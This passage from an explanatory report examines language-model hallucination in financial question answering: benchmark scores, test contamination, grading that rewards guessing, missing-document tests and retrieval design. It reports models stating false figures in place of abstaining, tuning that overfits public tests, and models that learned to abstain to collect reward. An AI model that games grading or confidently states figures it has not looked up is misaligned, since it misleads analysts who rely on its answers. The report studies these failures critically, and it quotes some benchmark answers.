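| GPT-5.6-Sol (2026) | Supplied with the question | 150 | 87% |
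| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Supplied with the question | 150 | 90% |
| Mint-Ag (2026) | Supplied with the question | 150 | 91% |

The rise from 19% to 73% is much too large to be chance, but it is only a rough measure of progress. The model and the search method both changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The marking also changed. In 2023, people marked the answers and could accept a different but defensible one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. They gave it only the answer and the reference answer, not the filing, so it may have failed some answers that a person would have passed. The 77% comes from only 45 questions, so the 73% is the better figure to compare with the 19%.

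The new result also omits the rate of false answers, which is the most important number for measuring hallucination. The judge model counted refusals as wrong, so the 27% of questions that gpt-5.4 failed could include any mix of refusals and false answers. GPT-4-Turbo gave false answers to 13% of the questions in 2023. If more than half of gpt-5.4's failures were false answers, it would have given them more often than GPT-4-Turbo did, despite answering nearly four times as many questions correctly.

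Models have improved much less on questions that came with the evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 128 correctly, the same number as GPT-4-Turbo almost three years earlier, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 135. Both are much stronger models than GPT-4-Turbo, so the gains are probably small because the test leaves little room for higher scores. Contestable reference answers and stricter marking could account for many of the remaining 15 to 22 failures. Wang and colleagues' own model, Mint-Ag, which they trained for financial work, answered two more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.8, too small a difference to show that it is better.

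Other setups produced different scores. The agent that Suresh and colleagues built reached 92%, but it searched a smaller collection of 84 filings. In *FinVerify* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got 22 of 67 FinanceBench questions wrong when given passages from the filings. FinanceBench therefore has no single current score, and a company choosing a system needs to know which model produced a score, how many filings it searched and who marked the answers.

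Vendors advertise higher scores. VectifyAI, which sells Mafin 2.5, a system for answering questions about financial documents, claims an accuracy close to 99%, or all but one or two of the 150 questions. VectifyAI says in *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* that human experts ruled on questions that were ambiguous, had several valid answers or were invalid. Such rulings are often necessary, and VectifyAI has published them along with its evaluation code.

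But the rulings make the score hard to compare with the others. With this many contestable answers, a system that scores 99% must have had some disputes decided in its favor, and here the seller arranged the marking. In Suresh and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini scored 94% even when it had the right pages. The difference between 94% and 99% is seven or eight questions, and different rulings on ambiguous cases could account for all of it. The claim is good evidence that the system does well on FinanceBench, but only weak evidence that it makes one error in a hundred on an analyst's own questions.

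### Public questions and training data

Islam and colleagues put the answers online with the 150 questions, so anyone who collects web pages to train a model can collect the answers too. Hugging Face also hosts a copy that someone else uploaded, with each answer in plain text next to its question. One entry pairs a question about 3M's capital spending in 2018 with the answer, $1,577 million. A developer who excluded the official files from the training data could still train on the copy. Spörer writes that public tests routinely end up in training data, which is why he kept his own questions off the web until publication.

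The 2026 scores suggest that memorized answers are not the main cause of the improvement. If models had memorized most of the 150 reference answers, they should score close to 100% when they are also given the evidence. Leading models scored 85% to 90%, and the gpt-5.4 agent failed on more than a quarter of the questions. Memorization could still have raised scores by a few points, which would be enough to change the order of the top systems.

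Testing a model without the documents would partly check for leakage. GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% of the questions correctly this way in 2023. A much higher score from a new model would suggest leakage but not prove it, because the model might have learned 3M's spending from the filing or from news reports. The 10,081 questions available only under license would allow a better test. If a system did much better on the public questions than on unpublished ones of the same types, the likely reason would be leakage or tuning.

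Tuning can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the answers. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested several methods in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and search tools to raise its score. One method, Meta-Harness, tuned an agent on 30 FinanceBench questions. The best tuned version scored 84% on those questions, compared with 81% for the original agent. On 45 questions not used in the tuning, it scored 67%, ten points below the original.

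Zhu, Huang and colleagues could see the drop because they had held back those 45 questions. A vendor that adjusts its product on all 150 public questions has none left to test for such a drop, and its customers would discover it when they used the product on their own filings.

### How people do on similar questions

FinanceBench has no human score, which makes a model's score of 73% or 90% hard to judge. The closest substitute comes from Financial Touchstone, a larger test that Spörer created in 2025 and updated in 2026. It has 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports from 22 countries, some more than 700 pages long. It asks the same six questions about each report, covering topics such as total revenue, cash flows and business segments. Human annotators answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, and 2.8% of their answers contained claims that the report did not support.

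Three of the 20 models that Spörer tested had higher accuracy than the annotators. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.7%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 83.5%. But more accurate models did not always hallucinate less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.08%, but ranked thirteenth in accuracy with 76.6%. Mistral 3 ranked fifth in accuracy with 81.3% and had a hallucination rate of 13.0%.

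The comparison with people gives the models an advantage. Each model received five passages that a search program had selected from the report, and Spörer left out questions for which the search had missed the necessary information. The annotators had to find the information themselves, and it counted against them when they failed.

Spörer's other figures allow a rough correction. He counted 20,682 failures across the 20 models and attributed 48.9% of them, or about 17% of all answers, to the search. If Claude Opus 4.6 failed on that share of the questions and answered 88.4% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 73%, roughly ten points below the human figure. A better search system would narrow the gap, and Spörer acknowledges that his was deliberately simple.

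The marking may also favor the models in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 judged most of the answers, including its own. Spörer corrected 82 reference answers after reviewing cases where a model disagreed with them. This removed real mistakes, but the review would have missed errors that the annotators and the models shared.

Spörer's hallucination rates also use a narrower definition than this report does. If a model takes a number from the wrong row or year, he counts an error but not a hallucination, because the number appears in the source. By that rule, giving Harrow Tools' 2024 margin of 11.0% as its 2025 margin would not be a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.08% hallucination rate is therefore far below the chance that one of its answers is false.

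The human annotators scored 82.8%, which Spörer regards as the most one could expect from analysts in ordinary work. They worked on the task full time for several weeks, without deadlines and with instructions to check every answer against the report. An analyst with an hour before a client meeting would probably do worse, so a system that scores below the annotators might still be as accurate as the person who would otherwise have looked up the figure.

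## Why a model states figures it has not looked up

GPT-4-Turbo attempted 19 of the 150 FinanceBench questions with no filing in its prompt and got five of those 19 wrong. It could answer without a filing because training on filings, news and financial websites sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its token probabilities. This training makes some figures likely continuations of questions about them. Other figures have little effect on the weights, but the model can still produce a number when asked for them.

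### Familiar sentences and rare figures

Annual reports are full of sentences like "Revenue was $4.2 billion, up 8% from the prior year." A model learns this form well, including the usual size of the numbers. But a small company's revenue in a given year may appear only in its 10-K and on a few data sites, so the model has few examples to learn it from.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare facts lead to errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper compares writing a true statement with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, a model cannot sort the birthdays it has not learned, and it will also make mistakes when it has to produce them. The share of false statements it generates is at least about twice the share it would sort wrongly.

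For facts with no pattern at all, the lower limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − sampling corrections − miscalibration

Alan Turing used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model with only that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the sampling corrections come to about two percentage points. Training a model to predict text tends to limit miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often it is right.

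Revenue is more predictable than a birthday, so the formula does not transfer exactly. A company that sold $3.9 billion of tools last year will probably sell between $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion this year. This predictability also makes wrong figures more believable. A model that has retained only the rough size of Harrow Tools could reply "$4.05 billion", and the number would not look odd.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, and they expect models trained on real text to make more errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a fact as any statement the source documents could contain, true or not. Under that definition, Lyft's mistaken forecast of 500 basis points would be a fact.

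### What models recall about company revenue

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could recall 197,011 annual revenue figures for 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022. They asked for each figure in one plain sentence, without supplying a document, and used a program to extract the number from the reply. They counted an answer within 10% of the true figure as a success, an answer further off as a hallucination, and a reply without a number as neither.

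Meta's Llama-3-70B succeeded for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995. The same trend appeared for 430 companies with records in every year, so changes in which companies were listed do not explain it. Shah and colleagues could not explain why all four models in the full test did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on the three years before. One possible reason is that less text about those years existed when the developers collected the training data.

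Company size mattered too. The table, calculated from the published regression results, shows the factor by which the odds rise when a company's market value is ten times larger. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Model | Odds of a figure within 10% | Odds of a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
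| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

Models state both correct and false figures more often for larger companies, which means they reply without a figure less often. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more confident about well-known companies and recent years. An analyst who gets good answers from a chatbot about Apple may trust it too much on the next large company.

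The 10% margin makes the models' recall look better than it is. Harrow's 2024 revenue of $3.9 billion is 7% below its 2025 revenue of $4.2 billion, so a model that gave the 2024 figure for 2025 would pass, though FinanceBench would mark that answer wrong. Shah and colleagues found similar trends with a 5% margin, but many companies grow by less than 5% in a year.

Their hallucination rate is also easy to misread because it is a share of the questions a model failed, not all questions. A model that succeeds on 54% of companies and has a hallucination rate of 90% gives false figures for 41% of companies.

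Shah and colleagues ran the test in February 2025, and newer models may have retained more. But GPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tried, did about as well as GPT-4o on a smaller sample of 8,600 questions. It improved mainly by giving fewer false figures for very recent years.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages of training discourage models from answering "I don't know" when they have not retained a figure, because developers work toward tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. If a model has a 30% chance of being right about Harrow's margin, for example, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

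"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Finance tests create the same incentive to guess when they count refusals as failures, as FinanceBench's 81% failure rate does.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and to penalize errors accordingly:

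| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Right | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong | −*t* ÷ (1 − *t*) |

If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) on average. The average is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a threshold of 0.9, the 30% guess about Harrow scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average.

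The right confidence threshold depends on the user. If a correct answer saves an analyst ten minutes and a wrong one takes an hour and a half to fix, an error loses nine times as much time as a correct answer saves, so the threshold should be 0.9. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match every penalty to real harm, and would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

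*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument in the journal *Nature*. The published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, tests four models on 4,326 short factual questions, with different instructions about when to abstain.

### What critics replied

Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, accepts the mathematics but doubts that companies will adopt OpenAI's remedy. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing argues that it would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. The version in Stuff adds that checking confidence takes more computing than guessing, and that business incentives in consumer AI favor fast, confident replies. This is a good objection for free consumer chatbots, but it applies less to a bank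 that pays for a research tool and bears the cost of its errors.

A model may give a false figure because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes doing so by comparing a model's replies to questions about obscure but real items with its replies to questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply is different for each.

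The objection is fair. The proof that guessing beats abstaining under right-or-wrong grading is short, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in products comes from such grading. Recent models differ widely in how often they guess, although their developers compete on many of the same tests. Live in the Future, a website, reports 2026 results from a general-knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. When GPT-5.5 failed to give a right answer, it gave a false one 86% of the time instead of abstaining. The rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to about 37% of them. The differences between models suggest that developers' own choices strongly affect how often a model guesses, whatever the public tests reward.

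### FinanceBench with a penalty for errors

Islam and colleagues counted the 2023 systems' right and wrong answers, so those systems can be scored under this rule. A system that refused every question would score zero.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, closed book | 14 | 5 | 9 | −1 | −31 |
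| Llama 2, shared store | 29 | 104 | −75 | −283 | −907 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, shared store | 29 | 20 | 9 | −31 | −151 |
| Llama 2, one store per filing | 62 | 81 | −19 | −181 | −667 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one store per filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 24 | −78 |
| Claude 2, long context | 114 | 32 | 82 | 18 | −174 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, long context | 118 | 26 | 92 | 40 | −116 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, oracle | 128 | 22 | 106 | 62 | −70 |

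At a threshold of 0.9, all eight configurations scored below 0, which is the score for answering nothing. GPT-4-Turbo with no document scored highest of the eight because it rarely answered. With the whole filing in its prompt, the same model scored 118 − 9 × 26 = −116. If it had refused 13 of the 26 questions it got wrong, it would have scored 1.

A configuration scores above zero only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds the threshold. The highest share was 85%, in the oracle setting, so no configuration could score above zero at a threshold of 0.9. But this result is sensitive to the marking. If another grader had accepted seven of the 22 oracle answers marked wrong, that configuration would have scored exactly zero.

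The prompt did not mention a penalty, and some of these models might have refused more often if it had. The scores therefore measure what the answers would have been worth to a user with a 0.9 threshold, not how well the models can follow such a threshold.

The same calculation can be applied to the 2026 results. Claude Opus 4.8, given the evidence, would score zero if all 15 of its failures were false answers, and higher if some were refusals. The gpt-5.4 agent that searched for its own evidence would score above zero only if at most 12 of its roughly 40 failures were false answers.

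### When memory and the filing disagree

Even with a filing in the prompt, a model may state a figure it retained from training instead of the one in the filing, because the prompt and the weights both affect the probability of each token. Kalai and colleagues call a reply that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and one that contradicts the training text or the outside world an extrinsic hallucination.

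Supplied text usually influences a model's answer more than figures remembered from training. GPT-4-Turbo went from 14 right answers to 128 when it was given the evidence pages, so it cannot have mostly ignored them. The risk that a remembered figure will override the supplied one is probably greatest for widely quoted figures about large companies, because the training text repeats the same number many times.

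Restated figures are one example. Suppose Harrow sells its garden-tools division in 2026. Under accounting rules for discontinued operations, Harrow may also remove the division's sales from earlier years' revenue in its next 10-K, lowering 2025 revenue from $4.2 billion to $3.7 billion. News articles and data sites may have repeated the old figure for a year, so a model could give $4.2 billion even with the new filing in its prompt.

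The old figure is right for a question about revenue as first reported, but a comparison with 2026 requires the restated one. Comparing 2026 revenue with the old figure gives the wrong growth rate. If 2026 revenue is $3.9 billion, growth is 5.4% against the restated figure, but a model that divides by the remembered $4.2 billion will report a fall of 7.1%.

A stock split has a similar effect on per-share figures. If Harrow has 100 million shares, its net income of $360 million is $3.60 a share. After a two-for-one split, later filings will show $1.80 for the same year.

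Events after the reporting period cause a different kind of conflict. A company may publish its December 31 balance sheet in late February, with notes describing important events in between. If Harrow borrows $300 million in January, it correctly leaves the loan off the balance sheet and discloses it in a note. A model that adds the loan to year-end debt gives a wrong figure for December 31, but one that leaves it out misleads a user who wants to know what Harrow owes today. The filing doesn't cover anything that happened after it was filed, and the model may have only an outdated figure from training.

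Users can prevent some of these errors by stating the date and whether they want the original or the restated figure. They can also ask for the page that contains the figure, since a number from memory will have no matching page.

### When the document is missing or wrong

Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, tested how models respond when a user's upload fails or the user attaches the wrong report. Their test, FailSafeQA, has 220 examples based on 10-Ks from 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018, with each filing cut to at most about 25,000 tokens. A language model wrote the questions. In one version, the prompt has the usual layout but no filing. In another, it contains a filing that the researchers confirmed by hand was unrelated to the question. In both cases, the model being tested should decline to answer and explain what is wrong.

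The other versions test whether a model can still answer when it should. They include misspelled, incomplete or nontechnical questions and a filing with simulated scanning errors. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptable. The table gives the share of acceptable replies for six of the 24 models. The "all versions" column counts an example only if the model replied acceptably to the original question and all four altered versions.

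| Model | Original question | All versions | Wrong filing | No filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 80% | 51% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 95% | 83% | 81% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 96% | 83% | 95% | 66% |

The models were much better at answering than at declining. DeepSeek-R1 handled 94% of the original questions, but when the filing was missing, it declined properly only 22% of the time. The models did worse when asked to write something, such as a blog post. Averaged over the cases where the filing was missing or wrong, o3-mini gave acceptable replies to 63% of questions but only 27% of writing requests.

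Kamble and colleagues write that o3-mini fabricated information in 41% of cases, but that number is the share of unacceptable replies across the two situations, and it probably overstates fabrication. They instruct the model not to fall back on general knowledge, so a correct figure from memory would also count as a failure. Such a reply is still risky, because the user would assume the figure came from the filing.

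They also describe a trade-off between answering robustly and declining when necessary, but say it needs more research. The table only weakly supports such a trade-off. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both handled 85% of examples in all versions, but Qwen declined far more reliably. A developer can apparently improve one ability without giving up much of the other.

All the authors worked at Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, the model that ranked first on declining to answer, with an average of 80%. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 79%, a difference of about four replies out of 440. The judge was also a Qwen model, which may have raised the scores of other Qwen models. Neither problem explains DeepSeek-R1's very low scores, and the dataset is public.

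The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Ordinary software can also easily remove some of the danger by detecting an empty upload before the question reaches the model, but Kamble and colleagues point out that it cannot detect an irrelevant filing in the same way.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply. It assigns some probability to opening with "I don't have access to" and some to opening with "Harrow's revenue was", and post-training changes how likely each one is. If the model opens with the second, it almost always goes on to state a figure.

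Models carry information about whether they are likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, helped predict whether its answer was accurate. They also include OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred replies, but matched much less closely afterward.

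A model can therefore give a false figure even when its internal computation contains signs of uncertainty. Researchers can measure those signs but have not fully explained how they lead to an answer in one case and a refusal in another. Shah and colleagues' results are consistent with a familiar company name making a model more likely to answer, whether or not it has retained the figure. They examined only the model's replies, so their results cannot confirm this.

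### What more refusals cost

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. But abstaining also removes right answers. Suppose a system is 95% sure of 60 answers and 70% sure of another 40, and is right exactly that often. If it answers everything, it gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If it answers only when it is at least 90% sure, it gives just the first 60 answers, with 57 right and 3 wrong. An analyst using the system avoids 12 false figures but has to look up 40 answers by hand, 28 of which the system would have got right.

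With a penalty of 9, that exchange is worthwhile because it raises the score from −50 to 30. It may not be worthwhile for a first look at a long list of companies, where someone will check every figure anyway.

Having a model abstain when its confidence is low works less well if that confidence is unreliable. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied answers based on retrieved passages and found that confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a threshold at that level would have let them through. The model also abstained on some questions that it usually answered correctly when it tried.

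Training can create new problems. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes models that learned to abstain to collect reward. The graders counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model that abstained and reported low confidence was rewarded for accurate confidence. The models' accuracy fell as they abstained more often.

A fixed penalty in training also builds in the same attitude to risk for every user, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). An earlier method put the confidence threshold in the prompt, but it failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a new method to fix this. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage abstention without retraining, which would suit firms that buy access to a model and cannot change its weights.

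Retrieval can prevent many refusals and guesses by putting the right page in the model's prompt. But Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails to return the answer.

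## Finding the right filing and page

A model with retrieval receives only the passages that the search returns. If they come from the wrong year's 10-K, the model can read them correctly and still give the wrong figure.

### From a PDF to a prompt

Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, compared twelve retrieval setups on the 150 public FinanceBench questions. Their simplest setup works in the usual way:

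1. A program converts each PDF to text and tries to preserve the headings and tables.
2. A second program cuts the text into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, at paragraph or sentence breaks where possible. Neighboring passages overlap by 100 tokens.
3. An embedding model, a neural network trained to give texts of similar meaning similar numbers, turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 3,072 numbers. A vector store holds the results.
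4. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to it.
5. The *k* highest-ranked passages go into the prompt with the question. Here *k* is 7.

The cosine similarity of a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p* is

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

The top half multiplies each number in *q* by the matching number in *p* and adds up the products. The bottom half is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

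An average FinanceBench filing splits into about 130 passages of this size, so a store of 360 such filings would hold roughly 46,000. The model receives only seven of them.

Errors can arise before the search begins, when a program extracts sections from a filing. Each Item heading in a 10-K appears twice, once in the table of contents and once above the section itself. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stopped at the first heading and extracted only 40 characters of NVIDIA's risk factors, so no search method could have found a risk factor in that text. After the researchers changed the program to choose the heading followed by the most text, it extracted 114,916 characters.

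### How the wrong year wins

Suppose an analyst asks for Harrow Tools' operating margin in fiscal 2022. The fiscal 2021 report has the sentence "Operating margin was 10.4%, compared with 9.8% in the prior year." In the fiscal 2022 report, Harrow changed the wording to "Income from operations was 11.1% of net revenues, compared with 10.4% in the prior year." Neither sentence includes its year, because the year is in a heading that ended up in another passage.

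Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation.

| Text | Vector | Length | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (4, 3) | 5 | |
| Fiscal 2021 passage | (12, 5) | 13 | 63 ÷ 65 = 0.969 |
| Fiscal 2022 passage | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 ÷ 25 = 0.960 |
| Passage on leases | (0, 5) | 5 | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.600 |

The search easily rejects the passage on leases. But the 2021 passage scores 0.009 higher than the 2022 one because it shares the phrase "operating margin" with the question. If *k* is 1, the model receives only the 2021 passage and will probably answer 10.4%. If *k* is 2, it receives both passages but no indication of which year each one describes.

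Margins this thin are common in real filings. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared passages from 25 10-Ks by five technology companies. Two passages from the same filing were on average only 0.054 more similar than two from different filings. If you drew one pair of each kind at random, the pair from the same filing would be more similar about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

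Much of the confusion between years arises because companies reuse their own text. For example, the software company Agilysys opened the business section of its May 2020 and May 2021 10-Ks with the same claim to more than 40 years of leadership in hospitality software. Confusion between companies has a different cause. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) points out that a passage's meaning does not include which company it belongs to. Two firms' warnings about supply-chain disruption mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors are close together.

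### Tables, fiscal years and abbreviations

Cutting a filing into passages can separate a table from the lines that explain it. If a cut falls halfway down Harrow's income statement, the second passage may contain "Net income 360 304" without the years above the columns or the words "USD millions". The overlap between passages helps only if the heading is within the last 100 tokens before the cut. Rajpurohit and colleagues leave tables out of their searchable text and plan to take the figures from XBRL data.

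Fiscal years cause errors even when a passage carries a date. Agilysys calls the year that ended in March 2020 fiscal 2020, but *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels that year's report 2019 in its test. Either label is workable, but a system that uses one when the user means the other will return a report that is a year off.

Some measures need figures from two statements. For Activision Blizzard's fixed asset turnover, a system has to find revenue in the income statement and property, plant and equipment in the balance sheet. An ordinary search scores each passage separately, so several near-copies of one statement can crowd the other out of the prompt. If a search finds each statement 80% of the time, and the two results are independent, it finds both 64% of the time.

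Analysts also write questions in a shorthand that filings don't use. *FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,703 queries from a service used by hedge fund and investment banking analysts. One was "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue". A search system has to identify MS as Morgan Stanley, recognize that CAGR (compound annual growth rate) requires revenue from several years, and set how many years "recent" covers. By a language model's count, about 90% of the queries contain at least three pieces of jargon or abbreviations. Most FinanceBench questions name the company and year, which makes the search easier than it is in practice.

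### What happens when the model must search: Fin-RATE

Jiang and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they rely on search instead of being given the right passages. They wrote 7,500 questions about 43 companies, using 2,472 filings from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions concern one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. The table shows the percentage of answers that were fully correct. Each retrieved score comes from the best of five search methods.

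| Model | One passage: supplied | One passage: retrieved | Comparison: supplied | Comparison: retrieved | Over time: supplied | Over time: retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.0 | 26.2 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 19.7 | 5.6 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 3.0 |

Every model did worse when it depended on the search. GPT-5 lost the most on comparisons, where the search has to find evidence on each company. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search found nothing on at least one of them, so the model had to make the comparison without evidence on that company.

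The two conditions differ in other ways, so the drops are only approximate. The supplied scores come from 2,500 questions of each type and the retrieved scores from 500. For the retrieved runs, Jiang and colleagues also left out comparison and over-time questions that needed more than five passages, which probably made the task easier. GPT-5 could search the web in the supplied condition but is listed without web search in the retrieved results.

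Jiang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That fits the GPT-5 results but not all of the others. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, answered only 3.3% of comparisons correctly even with all the evidence in its prompt, so better search could not have helped it much. Human experts scored between 83% and 92%, far above any model, even when the models were given the passages.

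The search methods were also weak by 2026 standards. Fin-RATE's passages average 2,649 words, but small embedding models like those tested typically process only the first few hundred tokens. Unless the team split the passages further, the vectors would have left out most of the text.

On questions about one company over time, keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, found evidence from the right year in 94.3% of cases, compared with 74.7% for vector search. A year such as "2022" is an exact string that keyword search can match, while an embedding model blends it with the rest of the passage. Vector search did better on comparisons, where companies describe similar things in different words.

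### Filtering and labeling passages

The most direct way to avoid results from the wrong company or year is to exclude those filings before the search. Rajpurohit and colleagues restrict each search to one company, its latest filing and the relevant section. This keeps out passages from competitors, but it would also exclude the 2021 report when a question is about 2021 and a newer report exists. If the section fits within 12,000 tokens, the model gets all of it. On 50 questions, their search put a correct passage among the first five results 76% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

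A filter can therefore do harm if it picks the wrong document, because the right passage can no longer be retrieved. Dadopoulos and colleagues had a small language model choose files based on one-sentence summaries and then rewrite the question. This had mixed effects on their scores, as the third and fourth rows of the table show.

| Search method | Plain passages | Passages with added context |
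|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 32.9 | not tested |
| Vector and keyword search | 30.4 | 37.6 |
| The same, with reranking | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| The same, with file selection and a rewritten question | 37.3 | 44.4 |

These are F1 scores, not percentages of correct answers. A judge model splits each answer into separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that the reference answer supports, recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the model's answer covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A correct answer can lose points for including true details that the reference answer doesn't mention. The scores are useful for comparing setups but can't be compared with FinanceBench's 19% or 85%.

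The experiment always combined file selection with rewriting, so it cannot show which of them lowered the score on plain passages. A difference of one or two points on 150 questions could also be due to chance. Software that matches the company and period against the filing's official record might do better than a language model reading summaries, but Dadopoulos and colleagues did not test it.

Adding context to the passages helped more consistently, raising the F1 score in every direct comparison. A language model wrote a short description of each passage, including its topics, the companies it mentions and the questions it can answer. The system then embedded the description together with the passage. The right-hand column shows the resulting scores.

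Even a plain label on each passage improves retrieval. Yousuf and colleagues put a line with details such as the company, form, section and year in front of each passage before embedding it. With an OpenAI embedding model, the share of questions with supporting evidence among the first five results rose from 33% to 55% for general questions and from 32% to 65% for more detailed ones. Removing the company and year from the label hurt the results most, while removing the section title had little effect. The test had only 120 questions, all made from 30 templates, and a language model chose which passages counted as evidence. The gains are still too large to dismiss, and labels are easy to add because a filing's record already contains the information.

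### Reranking, and what happened with banks' reports

Reranking adds a second, slower check. After the first search picks a few dozen candidates, another model processes each one together with the question and reorders them. Vector search can't compare a passage with the question this closely, because the system computes each passage's vector before anyone asks a question.

On FinanceBench, Dadopoulos and colleagues reranked 25 candidate passages and kept seven. The F1 score on plain passages rose from 30.4 to 38.9, and the share of claims in the answers unsupported by the retrieved passages fell from 26.0% to 12.2%. In Fin-RATE, keyword search put the right passage first for 17% of one-passage questions, and reranking raised this to 24%.

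Tests on banks' reports gave a different result. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinRAG-QA, which has 999 questions about ten figures, such as total assets and core capital, at 24 European and American banks. The answers are in annual reports and Pillar 3 reports, which banks publish under international rules to disclose their capital and risks. The reports average about 199,000 words, and their layout and terms vary by country and bank. The same figure may be in a table in one report and in a sentence in another.

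The next table shows how often the correct number appeared in the search results, out of 978 questions with a numerical answer.

| Search setup | In the first result | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings, plain passages | 16% | 54% |
| OpenAI embeddings, added context | 25% | 74% |
| The same, with reranking | 33% | 71% |
| Voyage AI embeddings, added context | 51% | 95% |
| The same, with reranking | 34% | 72% |

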